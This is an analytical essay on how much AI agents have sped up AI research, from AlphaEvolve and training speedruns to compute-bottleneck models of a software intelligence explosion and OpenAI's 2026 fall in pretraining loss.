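Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on quick tests like these. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. In May 2025 the company announced that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. According to the announcement, quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, this made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

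Speeding up the kernel could have saved at most about 5% of the training time. If the kernel takes a share f of the training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the saving is f·(1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19f. The total saving was 1%, so the kernel originally took about 5% of the training time.

Still, Google confirmed this gain on a frontier model, which most agent projects have not done. One per cent of a training run the size of Grok 4's is 5×10^24 FLOP, about 16 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A search using very short tests can therefore save many times more compute than it uses, although the result is an ordinary engineering improvement.

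OpenAI has reported a larger gain in the efficiency of running models. GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that a large model can check them all at once. OpenAI said the resulting improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Speculators were already a standard technique, so the agent contributed by carrying out a known method well.

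### Searching for better training recipes

Five-minute training runs use more compute than kernel tests, and their results are less reliable because a change that improves a small model may not improve a larger one. In March 2026, Karpathy reported that about 20 changes Autoresearch had found on a small version of nanochat also helped a version with twice as many layers. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

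The gain is real, and there is some evidence that it transfers to a larger model, though that model was still tiny by frontier standards. The agents' adjustments included new constants for the AdamW optimiser and an extra multiplier inside attention. Karpathy, quoted in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, called the adjustments real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research. He also found the agents timid when he gave them open-ended problems.

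*AutoScientists* tried to widen the search by having three teams of agents work on the network, the optimiser and the training schedule at the same time. Its seven improvements cover more areas than a single agent's usually do, but they are the same kinds of change, such as a different order of normalisation, new starting weights and a lower or higher final learning rate. One of the seven was only a new measurement of how noisy the starting model's score was.

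The gains can be larger on small problems that have had less public study. In the CIFAR-10 contest, which rewards fast training on small images, Hiverge's system cut the record training time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that this improvement does not stand out in the contest's history.

### Can agents invent a post-training method?

Experiments on post-training, the stage that includes RLHF and reasoning training, cost still more. In *Athanor* (2026), agents post-trained a model from start to finish on public data, for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. Once the system had removed most of the practical obstacles, the clearest remaining limit was the limited diversity of the agents' ideas. Prime Intellect had seen much the same problem with optimisers.

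Carrying out post-training is different from inventing a better way to do it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested invention directly. Epoch AI chose a recent paper that the models had never seen and asked agents to find their own technique that worked as well as the paper's. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

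This is an early result based on a single innovation, and an agent might do better on another. But it tests invention more fairly than the speedruns, where an agent can make steady progress by adjusting settings. It also suggests that agents need more than a score that takes little compute to measure, because these agents had a measurable target and still fell far short of it.

Agents have done worse when no automatic score exists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each received the central question of an unpublished conference paper, along with computing credits and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work. R&D World reports that the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. Reviewers complained of weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and reviewers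 who had spent months on the same question may have been harsh.

### One researcher and a whole pretraining run

Agents can now take on projects far larger than a speedrun if a person makes the main decisions. In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base, a language model for code that one researcher had pretrained from scratch with AI agents. *Silicon Valley start-up Mirendil proves large-scale pretraining no longer needs a huge team* (Yang, 2026) reports that the project took three and a half months and less than $10 million of compute. Agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging. The researcher set the direction, checked results and stepped in at key points.

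The model ranked second on code from seven projects left out of its training, behind Kimi K3 and ahead of several well-known open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Mirendil is also training two larger versions and says they are improving as expected.

This shows that agents can do most of the work of a serious pretraining run, including the preliminary experiments. But it does not isolate any method that the agents discovered, so we cannot attribute a compute-equivalent gain to them. Much of the model's strength could come from known techniques and its focus on code.

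### The missing transformer

No public result yet shows an agent finding a new method on the scale of the transformer. On small models, agents cut the number of training steps by 17% in Prime Intellect's test and the training time by about 23% in the CIFAR-10 contest. The gains confirmed on a larger model were 1% for Gemini and 11% for nanochat. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM even in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Matching that would take about 200 savings of 1% that all compound.

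Small gains can add up, however. From early 2025 to March 2026, no single speedrun record cut training time by more than 8%, but together the records cut it by more than half. An agent that never had a deep idea could still make rapid progress if it kept finding small ones. So far agents have tended to run out of small ideas too, and experiments by Prime Intellect and METR both suggest that the first gains come much more easily than later ones.

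None of these projects has measured how the gain from an agent's discovery changes over a wide range of model sizes. Karpathy's test used two sizes. AlphaEvolve's kernel was used in a frontier model, but its gain did not depend on what the model learned. No agent-made change to the network or optimiser has yet been publicly shown to progress as Muon did, from a speed contest to a trillion-parameter model.

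*How much has discovery accelerated?* tracked seven long-running optimisation problems, including both speedruns, and also found no clear acceleration in public discovery by August 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply over the same period. The paper describes this contrast as puzzling, since agents have done well on many individual optimisation problems.

Secrecy may explain part of it, since laboratories have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves. Unpublished discoveries by agents could have contributed to the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026. Public models may also be weaker at this work than the versions laboratories use internally. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said it had limited the model's help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models.

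The results of public tests also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In Prime Intellect's August test, the best model closed ten times as much of the gap to the human record as GPT-5.5, one of the two models in its May experiment. The limits seen in spring 2026 may therefore not last, though one of them, the shortage of new ideas, was still there in August.

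## How fast could AI software improve if compute stayed fixed?

The small gains that agents have found so far would matter much more if each one made the next easier to find. A software intelligence explosion would need this kind of loop, in which better software gives a laboratory more or smarter AI researchers.

People who model this loop often summarise it with one number, r. Doubling the cumulative research effort on AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r. If AI systems do all the research, and the number a laboratory can run is proportional to their efficiency, each doubling of cumulative effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long and progress accelerates, while when r is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long and progress slows. The threshold between the two is 1, and Anson Ho reports in an essay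 for Epoch AI that published estimates fall on both sides of it.

### How scale-dependent advances weaken the loop

The transformer's gain over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 because developers kept using more compute. If training runs stopped growing, this gain would level off, and new advances whose benefits depend on scale would be harder to detect.

Ho argues that existing models of the loop overstate r because they count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers. But he also thinks many estimates make r too low by assuming that software improves about threefold a year, while his best guess is tenfold.

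The two errors may roughly cancel. For a given growth in research effort, r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so replacing threefold with tenfold multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Forethought estimates that past progress would have been about half as fast at fixed compute, which brings r back to roughly its original value. Both corrections are uncertain, because Forethought's estimate covers only pretraining loss at one level of compute, and Ho's 80% interval for yearly progress runs from twofold to 50-fold.

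The size of the problem also depends on how one measures progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale-dependent advances count against a software intelligence explosion. He guesses the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months. Comparing a new model with the company's own methods from three months ago, instead of with an LSTM, avoids most of the error from growing compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 1.5-fold in three months, and even a gain as scale-dependent as the transformer's would rise by only about 12% in that time.

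Frequent measurement helps only people who can see the companies' measurements, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them. Estimates of r from public data often cover many years, so they still contain the error. Frequent measurement also can't show whether researchers would have found the latest improvements without larger experiments.

Training runs could keep growing for a while on fixed hardware. A laboratory that had been using a tenth of its chips for three months could use half of them for a year, which gives 20 times as much compute. This one-time gain would equal less than two years of growth at the recent rate.

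After that, a laboratory would need advances that work well at the scale it already has. According to Josephson, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that every leading company regularly finds ways to save compute, many worth about 1.2-fold, some about twofold and a few about tenfold. If the gains multiplied, a 100,000-fold improvement would take 63 of the small ones, 17 of the medium ones or five of the large ones. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, combined gains fell well short of the product of the individual gains, so a laboratory would probably need more.

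Ho suspects that such advances are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but accepts that a very large number of brilliant AI researchers might do better. He adds that the argument may not apply to better data, because laboratories might improve models quickly by building better reinforcement learning tasks, without larger training runs. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, but that compute bottlenecks do not rule it out. He gives roughly a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

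### A formula for researchers and compute

Scale-dependence limits what a laboratory gains from an advance. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, and economists have a standard formula for how far extra workers can make up for a shortage of equipment. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applies it to AI research:

Y = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

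Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is cognitive labour (the research done by people and AI systems). All three are expressed as multiples of their levels today. The weight α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace it. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution model.

If compute stays fixed, K is 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ), or 0.5^(1/ρ) with equal weights. When ρ is 0 and the weights are equal, the pace is the square root of L and has no ceiling. The table shows the pace for different amounts of labour.

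| Labour (today = 1) | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Davidson was answering an earlier Epoch AI post that used a value of about −0.4 for ρ, taken from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited number of perfect researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold, and even that pace would not last because new ideas become harder to find. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speedups of roughly 2 to 100 times.

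For AI research, Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He says the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it matters sooner, because with 1,000 times as much labour, progress is three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

The assumption of equal weights matters as much as ρ. With ρ at −0.4, reducing compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 56, while increasing it to 0.8 lowers the ceiling to 1.7. A forecast therefore requires an estimate of how scarce compute already is, which economic studies of factories cannot provide.

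### Why factories may be a poor guide

Davidson objects more broadly that the formula has never been tested near the range in question. Studies of ρ typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion could change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also tend to measure short-term effects. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make use of extra workers, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

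The studies also count workers without allowing for workers who become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could speed up progress that much. The survey is small and records only guesses, but the comparison illustrates how severe a bottleneck that value of ρ implies.

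A commenter on Davidson's essay points out that the formula treats labour and compute alike, so a shortage of people should limit progress as much as a shortage of compute would. The commenter estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of researchers grew by three or four. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights and a balanced start, the formula gives progress 5,500 times as fast for 1,000 times as much labour and 100 million times as much compute. With the same labour but only 10,000 times as much compute, progress is still 2,400 times as fast. The last four orders of magnitude of compute would have little more than doubled the pace, which is hard to reconcile with how much laboratories paid for them.

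A defender of the formula could reply that the start was not balanced, because compute was very scarce in 2012. In that case, adding researchers that year should have done almost nothing, which the commenter also finds hard to believe. A defender could also reply that a few researchers can use a lot of compute by running large automated searches, whereas many researchers have no equally simple substitute for chips. The formula cannot represent that difference, because it uses the same ρ in both directions.

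Davidson adds that progress could come by several routes, such as better-designed experiments, better data or software that helps a finished model use tools. Labs would put more effort into whichever route needed the least compute. An estimate based on today's mix of research could therefore overstate how much fixed compute would slow progress.

### Do experiments have to be near frontier size?

The formula treats compute as the scarce input, but researchers need compute mainly to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that capability on the same chips. Davidson argues that this undermines the formula's main assumption, because an intelligence explosion would increase both labour and the number of experiments.

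A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that researchers can't run more of these if compute stays fixed. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. Davidson also argues that if progress depended on near-frontier experiments, it should already have slowed, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer such experiments.

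Josephson answers that laboratories' "small" runs have themselves grown, which points to a serious gap in the historical argument. The past decade suggests that progress can continue while experiments shrink relative to the largest training runs, but it doesn't show what would happen if experiments stopped growing in absolute terms, as they eventually would if compute were fixed.

Some methods discovered in much smaller runs have kept their value as models grew, which limits the objection that only near-frontier tests can identify useful methods. Developers still use the transformer and mixture-of-experts, and Muon, first used in a training-speed contest, has since been used to train models with a trillion parameters. AI researchers can gain from running many small experiments even if the results are imperfect guides to what works at larger scales.

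In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each laboratory's mix of researchers and compute changed as the relative cost of the two changed. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit, but if it is below 1, there is a limit.

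Their simplest model gave a σ of about 2.6, or a ρ of about 0.6. When they replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, σ fell close to zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more of those experiments. The same laboratories therefore appear able to speed up either without limit or hardly at all, depending on what counts as a useful experiment.

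Four laboratories are a small sample, and outsiders have to estimate much of the data on their staff and compute. The method also assumes that the laboratories always chose a sensible mix of the two, although chips were often hard to obtain. It has the same weakness as the factory studies, because it measures what happened when laboratories hired more people, while an explosion would involve much smarter or faster researchers. The paper is most useful for showing which assumption the disagreement depends on. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to measure how quickly small experiments become less useful as the target run grows.

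Davidson and Ho reach similar forecasts through different arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, a range that includes Ho's 15%. A 100,000-fold increase would equal five years of progress at Ho's estimated rate, or more than ten years at threefold a year.

### Has AI labour already sped up research?

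Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that by late 2026 extra AI labour had already made progress about twice as fast without running into a compute bottleneck. He says this rules out the strongest bottleneck views but not a bottleneck that appears later. He also says the finding does not address scale-dependent algorithms, although METR's claim that there were no foreseeable bottlenecks counts slightly against them.

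The formula supports this cautious reading. With equal weights and ρ = −1, doubling the pace would take unlimited labour, so that value looks wrong. But doubling it takes 4 times as much labour if ρ is 0 and about 5.2 times as much if ρ is −0.4, and nobody can measure AI labour precisely enough to distinguish those two cases. In one attempt, listed among METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. He argues from this that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, but that is only a lower bound.

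It is also uncertain whether AI labour caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reasoning training, but later. If coding agents had provided a general boost, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, but each company sped up only once.

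### Could larger training runs open up new advances?

Scale-dependence can also support the case for an explosion, as Forethought argues. Each level of compute may have its own pool of possible advances, which researchers gradually use up, and more compute would give them a new one. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to the future, because the next pool could be much richer or much poorer than the last. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might draw on many algorithms that are unavailable at 10^27.

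Forethought's reasons for expecting richer pools are mostly analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, but people can do calculations that no other primate can. Organising 10,000 people well probably brings larger gains than organising ten. Neither analogy is much evidence of how many training methods remain to be found, and Forethought calls the question uncertain.

Some algorithmic improvements require a more capable model rather than more compute, so they could continue on fixed hardware. Reasoning training, for example, needs a base model that sometimes solves the problems, and better pretraining can produce one without more compute. Similarly, instruction tuning at first helped only large models, but within about a year it began to help much smaller ones. Other improvements depend on the hardware itself, such as a method that helps only when a model is too large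 for one chip.

These arguments matter for proposals to limit training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, which would make a capped run 243 times as effective after five years. It therefore also calls for restricting research on algorithms, which it acknowledges would be controversial. Forethought replies that if much of the past gain came from larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research.

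Forethought estimates that efficiency would double every 13 months if compute stayed fixed, a gain of about 25-fold over five years. That could be too high, because it comes mostly from a single change, the switch to transformers. It could also be too low, because it leaves out better data and reasoning training, and because a cap on single runs would not stop laboratories from running many more capped experiments with AI researchers.

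The reverse policy, slowing algorithmic progress while compute grows, looks harder to carry out. *AI 2040*, another proposal discussed by Forethought, would take this approach while raising the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If the gain from an overlooked advance grew with compute as quickly as the transformer's, that millionfold increase would make the gain almost 50 times as large. Researchers would find the advance harder to miss as compute grew, even in a careless experiment.

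### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss appears to offer a test of these views. Under an ordinary scaling law with steady growth in compute, loss should fall by a little less each year. Instead, according to Cotra and Denain's fitted trend, it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The exact change depends on the fit. METR's range is four to ten times faster, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

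Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. Loss then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research and also use the chips that had become available in the meantime. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left time for one or more larger runs.

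*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that a later model, which produced groundbreaking mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76. That improvement would take about 37 times as much compute, according to a rough calculation using the 2020 scaling exponent of 0.050. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 125-fold in three years, so better methods might not be needed to explain the improvement.

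But that exponent assumes all of the loss is reducible. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for transformers, the required gain is about 130-fold if 0.5 of the loss is irreducible and about 1,200-fold if 0.6 is. In the second case, better software would have to supply roughly a tenfold gain on top of the growth in compute. Nobody has published the irreducible loss for OpenAI's test set, so the record fits either explanation.

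In a personal comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI's post says that a wave of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but this forecast gives no reason to attribute the fall in 2026 to such a wave.

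Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. One would expect this if much of OpenAI's acceleration came from catching up on delayed work. But the two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

Changes in training data could also have affected the result. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and a model trained on more code would probably do better on that test even with the same algorithm and compute. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) found that the choice between code and web text made little difference in an analysis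 of 19 open models. This makes the concern less serious, but those models came from other developers.

Techkoll reports that general capability did not accelerate in the same way in 2026, as measured by either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they generate while working on a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. In Ivanov's data, scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, about half the rate of the leading open models. Much of the progress in software therefore happens outside pretraining. But developers were also increasing compute for training after pretraining, so this does not show what they could achieve with fixed compute.

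Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better software. OpenAI could measure software progress more directly by training a model with its latest methods and data on GPT-4's compute budget, which is probably now less than 1% of the largest run's. The drop in loss from GPT-4 would show how much software had improved at that budget. Training another model with the new methods on GPT-4's data would show how much of the improvement came from data.
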